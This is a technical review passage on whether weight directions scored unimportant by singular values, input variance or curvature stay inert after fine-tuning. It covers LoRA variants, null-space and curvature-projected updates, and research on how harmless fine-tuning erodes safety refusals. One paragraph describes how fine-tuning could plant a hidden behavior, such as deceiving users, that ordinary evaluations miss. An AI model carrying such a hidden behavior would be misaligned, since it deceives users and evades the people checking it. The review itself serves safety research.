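# Whether low-variance weight directions stay behaviorally inert after further fine-tuning

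## What makes a weight direction count as unimportant

A neural network computes an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, an algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples as a single number, the loss. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Developers of language models usually train a model once on an enormous general collection of text, which they call pretraining. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, narrower collection to give it a skill or manner it lacked.

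Each of a model's behaviors depends on some weights more than others, and researchers have many ways to estimate how much each part matters, called importance scores. Engineers delete low-scoring parts to make a model smaller. Other methods overwrite those parts, or confine later training to them, so that the model can learn something new without losing what it had. These other methods assume that whatever scores low for a behavior now will stay irrelevant to it as training continues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle that casts doubt on this assumption. Fine-tuning on harmless material such as math problems can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, even though refusal seems to depend on a small part of the weights that such training should miss.

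### Fine-tuning, LoRA and directions

Most of a language model's weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wx. In full fine-tuning every entry of every matrix is free to move, and the outcome is a complete new copy of the model, 175 billion numbers in the case of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ frozen and trains a correction to it:

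W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d-by-k matrix, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a square W₀ has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and BA can be added to W₀ afterwards. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they report that a rank of one or two can be enough. However, BA responds to at most r independent patterns in the input and writes at most r independent patterns to the output.

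A weight direction is a set of changes to many weights in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight by three units for every unit another falls. Moving along the direction means applying all these changes together, scaled by the same factor. A direction can span all the model's weights, in which case it is a vector with one entry per weight, or it can lie within one matrix, where the simplest case has the form uvᵀ. A change of this form adds u to the matrix's output in proportion to how much of v the input contains. Changing a single weight is a special case, but usually not a very informative one, because behavior tends to depend on combinations of weights.

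### Scores for a single layer

Any matrix splits into a sum of pieces of this simple form:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's and u's are the singular vectors. Within each set, they have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each σ is a singular value, the factor by which W stretches an input along the matching v. The pieces with the largest singular values are the principal components of the matrix, and those with the smallest are its minor components. Removing a piece means setting its σ to zero and adding up the rest. This causes a squared error of exactly σ² in the matrix, so dropping the smallest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of lower rank.

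That is why compression methods remove the directions with the smallest singular values. Hsu, Hua and colleagues point out in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) that this treats the singular values as an implicit importance score. Computing that score takes no data, so it is the same whichever behavior one cares about.

Input variance is the opposite kind of measure because it uses only data and no weights. It comes from the input covariance matrix, which is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over many examples run through the model, where x is the input to a layer and x̄ is the mean input. The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions along which inputs vary independently of each other, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. A few directions can hold most of the variance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of the 768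 dimensions held 90% of it after block 3 of the small language model GPT-2.

Directions with variance close to zero make up the near-null space of the inputs. If the inputs' mean along those directions is also close to zero, a change to W that responds only to them barely affects the layer's outputs on such inputs. The mean matters because variance is computed after subtracting it. If every input has the value 5 along some direction, the variance there is zero, but adding 1 to a weight that responds to that direction shifts every output by 5. Averaging xxᵀ without subtracting the mean accounts for this shift, so it is the better way to find directions where changes to W leave the outputs nearly the same.

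### Curvature

Singular values and input variance describe one layer, whereas behavior comes out at the end of the whole network. Curvature connects the two. Write θ for the list of all weights, L for the loss on data that represent the behavior, and Δ for a change to the weights. For small changes,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇LᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, which leaves ½ΔᵀHΔ. A step of length s along a direction u of length one then costs ½s² times uᵀHu, and uᵀHu is the curvature along u. The direction is sharp if that number is high and flat if it is close to zero.

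Real models are rarely exactly at a minimum of L. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by redefining L as the distance between the changed model's outputs and the original model's. This distance is zero when nothing has changed and cannot be negative, so the gradient at that point is zero by construction.

For a model that outputs probabilities, a natural distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The Fisher information matrix F then takes the place of H. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) gives the divergence between the model before and after the change as ½ΔᵀFΔ, plus an error that shrinks with the cube of the size of Δ. F is the average of the gradient of log p(y|x) times its own transpose, taken over inputs x from the data and outputs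 y sampled from the model. Each diagonal entry is therefore the average squared gradient for a single weight. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) lists three convenient properties of F: it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it needs only first derivatives, and it never assigns a negative curvature. Many papers use the dataset's labels instead of outputs sampled from the model, which gives a somewhat different matrix called the empirical Fisher.

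Springer and colleagues compute F separately for each skill, such as refusing harmful requests. They use its eigenvectors to define a sensitive subspace, which is the span of the few sharpest directions for that skill at that checkpoint. They treat movement outside this subspace as locally benign.

F is usually too large to store in full. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, so its block of F has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), approximates that block using two much smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average of aaᵀ over the inputs a to the layer, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The block is approximately G ⊗ A, which means multiplying every entry of G by the whole of A. Storing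 A and G takes about 34 million numbers.

The approximation also makes curvature easy to interpret. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the direction uvᵀ has curvature λμ. Here μ measures how large the inputs are along v, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the layer's output along u. A direction can therefore be flat because the inputs are small along v or because the loss barely depends on the output along u. K-FAC gets this simple form by assuming that inputs and gradients are statistically independent, and its usual form also ignores interactions between layers. Either assumption can fail in a real model.

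### One phrase for several scores

Researchers apply the phrase "low-variance" to nearly all of these measures. Salfati uses it for activations, the numbers that flow between layers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two models after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on code, and applies "variance" to the singular values of the difference between their weights. The top ten singular values explain only 10 to 19% of that variance in each layer. In the Bayesian usage of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, by contrast, a low-variance weight is an important one. They treat Fisher information as a precision, the inverse of a variance, so a weight has low variance when the data determine it precisely. Here, a low-variance direction means any weight direction that has a low singular value, low Fisher or Hessian curvature, or low variance in the inputs it responds to, with the measure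 named wherever the difference matters.

The choice of measure often matters, as a layer with two inputs and two outputs shows. Let W = diag(10, 0.1), so that the layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, respectively. Both outputs then have a standard deviation of 1, so the two components contribute equally to the layer's output, although one singular value is 100 times smaller than the other. If the loss is half the squared change in the layer's output, averaged over inputs, the curvature along each diagonal weight is the mean square of the input it multiplies.

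| | Component with weight 10 | Component with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 10 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of its input | 0.1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of its output | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature | 0.01 | 100 |
| Distance at which the loss reaches 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Loss from removing the component | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing either component does the same damage, but pruning by singular value would discard the one with weight 0.1. Someone looking for a flat direction to train in would avoid that component, because its curvature is 10,000 times higher than the other's.

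Similar mismatches occur in trained networks. Hsu and colleagues saw that the smallest singular values of the language model BERT were not the least important to its task, so they weighted the compression error by Fisher information instead of counting every matrix entry equally. With a third of the ranks kept, plain truncation lowered BERT's average score on a set of language tasks from 84.1 to 42.9, while the Fisher-weighted version lowered it to 59.4, even though it reconstructed the matrices no more accurately. Another round of fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, raising the scores to 80.1 and 82.2, respectively. *Compressing What Matters* (2026) still builds on the contrast between plain decomposition, which counts all parameters as equally important, and Fisher-weighted decomposition.

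Input variance alone is also a poor measure of importance. Salfati kept only the eight highest-variance dimensions of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8, which preserved about 95% of the variance, but perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) rose from 47 to 3,441. Salfati's explanation is that importance is variance times sensitivity, and that sensitivity was spread about evenly over all 768 dimensions. The study has a single author at a small company, used a small evaluation set, and concerns directions in activations, not weights. Still, the effect is far too large to be noise, and multiplying variance by sensitivity is consistent with both the table above and the K-FAC formula.

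### A price per unit of movement

For the curvatures in the table, 100 and 0.01, the loss, ½ × curvature × distance², reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 along the sharp direction and 10 along the flat one. The weights can therefore move a hundred times farther along the flat direction before reaching the same loss, but the loss still grows with distance and is already 2 at distance 20.

Xiao and colleagues describe the added loss in terms of curvature and the size of the update. If no direction open to training in a layer has a curvature above κ, then under the quadratic approximation that layer adds at most ½κ‖ΔW‖² to the loss, where ‖ΔW‖ is the overall size of the change to its matrix. The choice of directions determines κ, but ‖ΔW‖ depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the data.

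Small increases in loss also add up across directions. If 10,000 directions each have a curvature of 0.01, moving a distance of 1 along any one of them raises the loss by a negligible 0.005, but moving that far along all of them raises it by 50. This is a realistic case because a large model has far more flat directions than sharp ones, and fine-tuning can move the weights along many of them at once.

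The score also depends on a quadratic approximation of the loss. In the two-weight example the loss is exactly quadratic, so the formula holds at any distance. In a real network, the terms the formula leaves out grow with the cube of the distance. The score is therefore least reliable for long moves along flat directions, which appear to raise the loss very little.

### Four meanings of "inert"

Calling a low-scoring direction inert can mean any of these:

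- Removing the component changes nothing.
- A small move along the direction changes nothing.
- Later training will not move the weights along it.
- The direction will still score low after that training.

People slide between them easily, and none guarantees the next.

The effect of removing a weight doesn't predict the effect of changing it slightly, or vice versa. In the table, moving the flat weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00005, while removing it, a move of 10, raises the loss by 0.5. If the weight of 0.1 were zero instead, removing it would change nothing, but adding 0.1 back would raise the loss by 0.5 because the input it multiplies is large. A singular value of zero is therefore no evidence that it is safe to change the weights along that direction.

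The estimate can be wrong even for small moves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise confined to the null space of the Fisher matrix, which by their approximation should not affect the output, hurt the agent's score as much as noise scaled to be smaller on the important weights. They concluded that they had been "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". Their approximation kept only the matrix's diagonal, one number per weight, so the error may be partly due to that simplification rather than to curvature itself.

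Whether training moves the weights along a direction depends on the gradient of the new loss, which a score for the old behavior doesn't measure. That gradient may well be largest along directions that barely affect the old behavior. The amount of movement also reveals little about behavior. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, training changed nearly all 64 layers by similar amounts, but swapping layers between the two models showed that the first and last quarters were "nearly inert" and that the middle half accounted for the whole difference in behavior.

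Conversely, an edit can survive in the weights while the behavior it produced fades. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights had been deliberately edited to include a behavior-shifting direction. Further fine-tuning made the behavior revert, in some cases substantially, but undid on average only 0.4% of the edit and never more than 2%. The fine-tuning updates fell on the edited direction 2.9 times as heavily as on random directions, but they pointed almost at right angles to the change that would have reversed the edit.

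A direction that scores low now can score higher after further training. Suppose a network computes a·b·x from an input x with a mean square of 1. When a is zero, changing b has no effect, and the curvature along b is zero. If training raises a to 3, the curvature along b becomes 9, even though b has not changed. A similar effect may explain why, in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), removing the smallest singular values from BERT before fine-tuning barely affected its final accuracy, while removing them after fine-tuning lowered it sharply.

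A weight direction is inert if changes along it, up to a stated size, have no measurable effect on a named behavior on named inputs. The definition has to specify the behavior because one edit can spare some abilities and damage others. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed flat directions from a language model and found that logical reasoning survived but arithmetic accuracy fell by around a third.

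Measurements of curvature need to specify the inputs because curvature is averaged over them. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorized sentences depends on a different direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that sentence and zero for the others. Each direction's average curvature is then 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every sentence has an average ten times higher. Merullo and colleagues give this as the reason why the directions that memorized text depends on are sharp for individual examples but flat on average.

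### Losing an old behavior and gaining a new one

A score computed on examples of some behavior can help predict damage to that behavior, but it can't rule out that the model will start doing something else. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep two datasets apart: a preservation set for what should stay the same and a task set for what the model should learn. They compute curvature on the preservation set only, then train on the task set within the flat directions. The method is useful only if changes in these directions, which are flat for the old behavior, can still produce the new one.

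The same property is a risk when the new behavior is unintended. Suppose that ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, and fine-tuning adds 1 to a weight that responds to it. The output then changes by about 0.01 on ordinary inputs, which is too little for any test on them to detect. But an unusual prompt with a value of 50 along that direction changes the output by 50. In a safety evaluation, curvature measured on refusals is relevant to the risk that a model loses an existing behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, but it may be irrelevant to the risk that the model gains a new one, such as deceiving users about a particular subject.

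Researchers hold three competing views about what happens to low-scoring directions once training resumes. The first is that these directions are safe to change, because a low score correctly identifies directions that the old behavior does not use. The second is that the scores are accurate when taken, but training changes which directions matter, so a safe direction can become a sensitive one. The third is that the directions were never inert, and the scores failed to detect their effects.

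## The case that unimportant directions are safe to change

The argument that low-scoring directions are safe to change starts from their number. A large model has far more weights than any one behavior needs, so most directions are nearly flat for that behavior. Researchers who track how a network's final weights depend on its starting weights have found that training leaves most directions almost unchanged. If a model can learn a new skill within the flat directions, it doesn't have to lose an old one. The argument holds even if these directions have some effect, as long as an update confined to them does less damage than an equally useful update elsewhere, which experiments can check.

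### Deleting weights and anchoring them

In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used curvature to decide which weights to delete from a network, a method they called Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting a weight θᵢ means moving it a distance of θᵢ to zero. Under the quadratic approximation, this raises the loss by

sᵢ = ½Hᵢᵢθᵢ²

LeCun, Denker and Solla called sᵢ the weight's saliency. They derived the formula by assuming that the network is at a minimum of its loss and that the weights don't interact, so only the diagonal of the Hessian matters. They deleted the weights with the lowest saliency, retrained the others, and recomputed the saliencies before each new round of deletion, so their method never relied on a score staying valid through further training.

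Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same quadratic estimate to restrain later training. Once a network had learned task A and reached the weights θ*, they trained it on task B by minimizing

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, Fᵢ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight i on task A's data, and λ sets how much the old task matters. They called the method elastic weight consolidation because the penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ. Training on task B can therefore move weights with a low Fᵢ almost freely. On sequences of image-classification tasks and Atari games, networks trained with the penalty forgot much less than those trained without it.

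The penalty discourages damage but doesn't limit it, so a large enough gradient from task B can still move an important weight. As Xiao and colleagues point out, no value of λ corresponds to a particular amount of damage, so developers learn how much the old behavior has changed only after training. This is one reason to restrict which updates are possible.

### Updates that leave a layer's output unchanged

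For a single linear layer, there is a restriction that works perfectly. Let the columns of a matrix X be all the inputs that the layer receives while the model performs the old behavior. After an update ΔW, the layer's outputs on them are

(W + ΔW)X = WX + ΔWX

If ΔWX = 0, the outputs are exactly what they were. This involves no quadratic approximation, and it holds however large ΔW is.

The condition means that every row of ΔW is at right angles to every old input. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for the span of the old inputs, then P = I − UUᵀ satisfies PX = 0, so multiplying any proposed update by P on the right enforces the condition. If the layer takes in 4,096 numbers and the old inputs span 1,000 dimensions, the update can still respond to the other 3,096.

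The guarantee also holds across multiple layers, as long as every layer's update meets the condition exactly. The first layer's outputs stay the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs and its outputs stay the same too, and so on through the rest of the network.

In practice, an exact null space is rarely available, because several thousand varied inputs will usually span all 4,096 dimensions. The best alternative is to choose directions along which the inputs are small. If their mean square is at most μ along every permitted direction, the mean squared change in the layer's output is at most μ‖ΔW‖². The size of the update therefore matters, although it made no difference in the exact case. With μ = 0.0001, an update of size 1 changes the output by at most 0.0001 on this measure, but an update of size 100 can change it by 1.

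Updating several layers also becomes a problem. A small change in the first layer's output gives the second layer inputs it did not receive before. The second layer's update doesn't change its output on the old inputs, but it may respond strongly to the difference between the old and new inputs, and the original weights of later layers may amplify the result.

Even an update confined to the exact null space of X is guaranteed to preserve outputs only for inputs in the span of X. If a new input has a component outside that span, the update can change its output by any amount. This matters for defenses that use null spaces to protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning, because nobody can collect every harmful request in advance.

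### Small singular values as free space

Null-space methods of this kind need examples of the old behavior, which developers may not have. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiLoRA*, rely on the singular values of the weights instead. They split each matrix into a principal part W_p, which they freeze, and the r smallest components, which become the starting value of LoRA's trainable product:

W = W_p + BA, with B = U_m√Σ_m and A = √Σ_m V_mᵀ

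The subscript m marks the minor singular vectors and values. Training starts from the original model, as in ordinary LoRA, but the trainable part begins in the minor directions. Wang and colleagues argue that the large components hold the important pretrained knowledge and that the small ones hold "noisy or long-tail information", which training on the new task can overwrite.

PiSSA, which Meng, Wang and Zhang proposed in 2024, instead trains the principal components and freezes the rest, aiming to learn faster and come closer to full fine-tuning.

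Wang and colleagues compared forgetting by training the language model LLaMA2-7B on math problems with each method, then measuring how far its predictions on Wikipedia text had moved from the original model's. The loss, on which lower is better, was 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for ordinary LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. One would expect this order if directions with small singular values are safe to change.

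The two teams disagreed about which method learns the new task better. PiSSA's authors had reported that it beat both LoRA and the training of minor components. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with PiSSA's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which people choose before training) and then with their own. The winner changed, as these average accuracies on two math benchmarks show:

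| Hyperparameters | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA's | 23.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| MiLoRA's | 33.7% | 30.8% | 35.1% |

Neither row is a fair test, since each method may need its own learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for LoRA and nine variants. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's, and its sharpest direction at the start of training had about ten times the curvature. These results are consistent, because large steps overshoot in sharp directions, so the best rate tends to fall as the highest curvature rises. Lee and colleagues measured this curvature on the new task, with respect to A and B, so it explains the dispute about hyperparameters but doesn't show that principal components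 matter more for old behavior.

Lee and colleagues mainly compared accuracy, not forgetting. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the MiLoRA paper, later reused the settings Lee and colleagues had selected and tested how much general knowledge each model kept. They trained two models, each on math and on code. MiLoRA kept more knowledge than PiSSA in three of the four comparisons, but more than ordinary LoRA in only one. The advantage of training minor components is therefore less reliable than the original forgetting scores suggest.

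### What happens when small components are trained

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, found that training components from the middle of the spectrum can be better than training the largest or smallest ones. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, whose layers have 768 components, and fine-tuned slices of 32 neighboring components on other image datasets. On one of these, Caltech-101, every slice they list reached between 91.4% and 91.9% accuracy. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7.2 points after training the largest components, 5.8 after training the smallest, and 4.0 after training a slice that started at component 256. The disadvantage of training the largest or smallest components grew with longer training.

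This happened even though the smallest components were the least important by the usual test. When Quercia and colleagues deleted components from the original model one at a time, the damage fell steadily from the largest component to the smallest. In *KaSA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) even delete the smallest components as noise before fine-tuning begins.

Training a component is different from deleting it. MiLoRA initializes A and B in the minor directions, but nothing keeps them there, and as they change, their product can come to overlap with the frozen principal components. Quercia and colleagues measured the trained weights along the original singular vectors and found this overlap. Training the largest or smallest components altered the very largest component more than training the middle ones did. It is less clear why training the smallest components should have a greater effect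 than training the middle ones.

The results for language were more mixed. On math problems with LLaMA-2, a slice starting at component 3,072 of 4,096 reached 43.0% accuracy with a forgetting loss of 3.61. With their own learning rates, MiLoRA did worse on both measures (40.2% and 4.27), while PiSSA had lower accuracy (39.5%) but also a lower forgetting loss (3.26). The clearest advantage of the middle components was that they could be trained at a higher learning rate, at which some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed altogether.

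If the trouble is that updates drift out of the minor directions, the obvious remedy is to hold them there. Jo and Kim (2025), in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, do so by freezing the minor singular vectors and training only a small matrix M between them:

ΔW = U_n M V_nᵀ

After each task, Jo and Kim added ΔW to the weights and recomputed the singular vectors before starting the next one. They tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training it on eleven image datasets in turn. The final average accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 79.9% for LoRA and 77.4% for MiLoRA. When they also let the singular vectors change during training, accuracy fell to 77.3%, almost the same as MiLoRA's.

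They also compared training the smallest, largest and random directions. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.6 points with the smallest directions, 4.4 with the largest and 4.6 with random ones. This is good evidence for the view, because the rank was 128 in each case. Forgetting with the smallest directions still rose from 1.5 points at rank 32 to 5.1 at rank 256, so the room for safe changes is limited.

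The exact guarantee from the previous section does not apply here because this null space belongs to the weights rather than the inputs. Jo and Kim prove that the update overlaps little with the existing weights, which they describe as "a local stability condition rather than a full function-level guarantee". In the earlier example of a layer with weights of 10 and 0.1, the minor direction was much sharper than the major one.

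### CurvDelta

Xiao and colleagues' method, CurvDelta, avoids that mistake by choosing directions according to curvature. They first run the preservation set through the original model to compute each layer's two K-FAC matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its output. For each matrix, they find the leading eigenvectors that account for a chosen share γ of the total, such as 90%, and rule them out. With P_in and P_out as the projections onto what remains, the update to the layer is

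ΔW = P_out δ P_in

where δ is a matrix of the same shape as W that training can change freely. The projection on the right stops the update from responding to common patterns in the inputs, much like the null-space projection above. The one on the left stops it from writing to parts of the output that strongly affect the model's predictions.

The highest remaining curvature, κ, is the product of the largest eigenvalues left on the two sides. The method is conservative because it also rules out low-curvature directions that are strong on one side but very weak on the other. Even so, removing 500 dimensions from each side of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would still leave 77% of its weight-space dimensions available.

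CurvDelta trains every entry of δ. A cheaper version, CurvLoRA, replaces δ with LoRA's product BA and projects B and A separately.

Because the projections are part of the formula for ΔW, the update lies in the chosen space at every step, whatever the optimizer does to δ. Projecting the gradient instead doesn't ensure this. Suppose the only permitted direction raises one weight three times as much as another. A projected gradient has the right proportions, but Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Its first step would raise both weights by about the same amount, which is outside the permitted direction. Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale steps this way, so the two approaches are equivalent when it is used.

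Capping the curvature at κ limits each layer's estimated cost to ½κ‖ΔW‖², because the squared distances moved along the K-FAC directions add up to ‖ΔW‖². Adding the layers together gives

preservation loss ≲ ½ Σ κ‖ΔW‖²

If the right-hand side is below a tolerance ε, the method should change the model's predictions on the preservation set by at most ε.

### Results on learning and unlearning

Xiao and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B on about 100,000 math examples or 104,000 code examples. The preservation set was 256 passages of web text. Each cell in the table shows average accuracy on the new task, followed by average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MMLU). Replay means mixing preservation examples into the training data.

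| Method | Gemma, math | Gemma, code | Llama, math | Llama, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 / 24.2 | 7.1 / 24.2 | 0.0 / 45.6 | 15.9 / 45.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.3 / 18.1 | 20.0 / 21.6 | 36.0 / 31.7 | 38.5 / 40.4 |
| Replay | 21.6 / 14.4 | 19.1 / 23.1 | 36.6 / 42.5 | 40.3 / 40.8 |
| LoRA | 20.4 / 15.6 | 17.3 / 23.1 | 34.2 / 32.3 | 38.2 / 44.0 |
| PiSSA | 20.4 / 13.6 | 19.0 / 21.6 | 32.9 / 39.5 | 33.6 / 38.8 |
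| MiLoRA | 21.0 / 15.2 | 17.0 / 22.1 | 34.3 / 42.4 | 36.8 / 37.2 |
| CurvLoRA | 19.2 / 21.3 | 18.6 / 23.1 | 33.3 / 44.7 | 38.9 / 43.5 |
| CurvDelta | 21.2 / 22.9 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 34.7 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 44.4 |

CurvDelta learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning, or more, and kept more general knowledge in all four cases. The largest difference was on Llama's math training, where full fine-tuning reduced general knowledge by 13.9 points and CurvDelta reduced it by 3.8. Simple replay did better than CurvDelta on both measures in that case, but it did far worse than CurvDelta at preserving Gemma's knowledge during math training.

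The same approach works for unlearning, training a model to lose specific knowledge and keep the rest. In the TOFU benchmark, a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget a tenth of the authors, CurvDelta cut the probability of the forgotten answers from 99.2% to 6.5%, while the model's general usefulness score rose from 62.7 to 63.2. Full fine-tuning cut the probability only to 14.4% and lowered the usefulness score to 38.9.

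CurvDelta did less well on MUSE, a benchmark built on the text of real books. It reduced the verbatim recall score from 99.7 to 11.6, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 69.1 to 55.8. A model retrained without the unwanted text scored 68.6 on that knowledge.

The most direct test of this view is a smaller experiment on TOFU, in which Xiao and colleagues replaced the low-curvature space with a high-curvature or random one of the same dimension. At the highest learning rate, both alternatives made the model less useful and still removed less of the unwanted knowledge. Only the choice of directions differed, so low curvature seems to identify directions in which a model can change with less loss of usefulness.

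### Testing the bound

The bound is much less useful for predicting how far the model will change. In TOFU experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, Xiao and colleagues compared it with the measured KL divergence between the original model and the CurvLoRA model on the data to be preserved. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and γ at 0.9, the bound was 0.000000012 and the measured divergence was 0.013, about a million times larger. Across the nine settings they tried, the measured divergence was roughly 2,400 to a million times the bound.

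They describe the local estimate as working on "a smaller numerical scale" and stress that both quantities follow the same trends. Both did fall with a higher γ and rise with a higher learning rate, but by very different amounts. At the lowest learning rate, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the bound by a factor of 139 and the measured divergence by a factor of 3. The bound can help to rank settings, but it would badly mislead a developer who used it to keep the divergence below a chosen ε.

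The ratio of the measured divergence to the K-FAC estimate varied about thirtyfold between settings, so a simple scale error in the curvature estimates cannot fully explain the discrepancy. Such an error, for example dividing by the number of tokens once too often, would multiply every estimate by the same factor. The loss may not be quadratic over the distance the weights moved, and K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which also weaken an approximate null space. The published comparison doesn't separate these causes.

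The size of the update also matters. Plain LoRA has no projection, yet its divergence in the same TOFU setting was only 0.043, compared with 0.149 for CurvDelta, which trains a full matrix. LoRA also removed less of the unwanted knowledge. It is fairer to compare methods of the same type, and in those comparisons the projection lowered divergence, from 0.043 with LoRA to 0.013 with CurvLoRA, and from 0.624 with full fine-tuning to 0.149 with CurvDelta.

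The preservation set is another source of error. With only 256 passages, a direction can look flat because none of them uses it, and a method that searches for the flattest directions will tend to pick such cases. The general-knowledge results are reassuring because the three tests differ from the web text that Xiao and colleagues used to measure curvature. In the unlearning experiments, where the preservation set came from the benchmark itself, varying its size from a quarter of the size of the data to be forgotten to four times that size made little difference. These results don't show what happens to behaviors that are rare in ordinary text, such as refusing dangerous requests.

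Xiao and colleagues also measure curvature only once, before training. Their projection keeps the update within directions that were flat for the original model, but those directions may become sharper as the weights move. Jo and Kim recompute their null space before every task, and LeCun, Denker and Solla recomputed their saliencies after every round of retraining. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions even when it starts in flat ones.

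## The case that training changes which directions matter

Springer and colleagues' explanation of how harmless fine-tuning can damage refusals is the most detailed version of the view that a direction's low score is accurate at first but becomes outdated. It combines two claims: the weights' path bends toward directions that were sharp from the start, and flat directions become sharp as the weights move. The difference matters for designing defenses, because restricting updates to a fixed flat space stops the weights from drifting into the initially sharp directions but can't stop the flat ones from becoming sharp.

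### Why a random update should be harmless

Suppose that fine-tuning moved a model's n weights a distance η in a random direction. Springer and colleagues prove that the expected rise in the safety loss would be

η² Tr(F) / 2n

plus an error of order η³. Here F is the Fisher matrix for a safety skill such as refusing harmful requests, and Tr(F) is the sum of its eigenvalues, so Tr(F)/n is the average curvature. If a few directions hold nearly all the curvature, the average is tiny. A random direction also has only about d/n of its squared length inside any given subspace of d dimensions. For a model with 3 billion weights and a sensitive subspace of 1,000 dimensions, that is one part in three million.

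Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which 100 ordinary instruction-following examples were enough to weaken a model's refusals, and others in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. In another experiment they cite, altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. The damage also varied widely between datasets, and the similarity of their content to safety data predicted it poorly.

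The random model could be wrong because gradients are not random and F may change as the weights move. If the first gradient has a sizable component in the sensitive subspace, the weights move into that subspace at a steady rate, and the safety loss grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues focus on the harder case, in which the gradient starts out almost at right angles to every sensitive direction.

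### The Alignment Instability Condition

Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, and P for the projection onto the sensitive subspace, the span of the d sharpest directions of F. Springer and colleagues define the Alignment Instability Condition as the combination of three properties:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number ε.
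- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first step barely enters the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

The last property involves the acceleration of the weights. If they follow the gradient downhill continuously, their velocity is −g, which changes at the rate ∇g g as they move. P keeps only the part of this acceleration that points into the sensitive subspace, and F^½ weights that part by how much the safety skill depends on it. A large γ therefore means that the path curves toward directions that matter for safety, even though it starts in a direction that doesn't.

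The proof begins by expanding the path to second order in the training time t, which for plain gradient descent is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps:

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t² ∇g g + O(t³)

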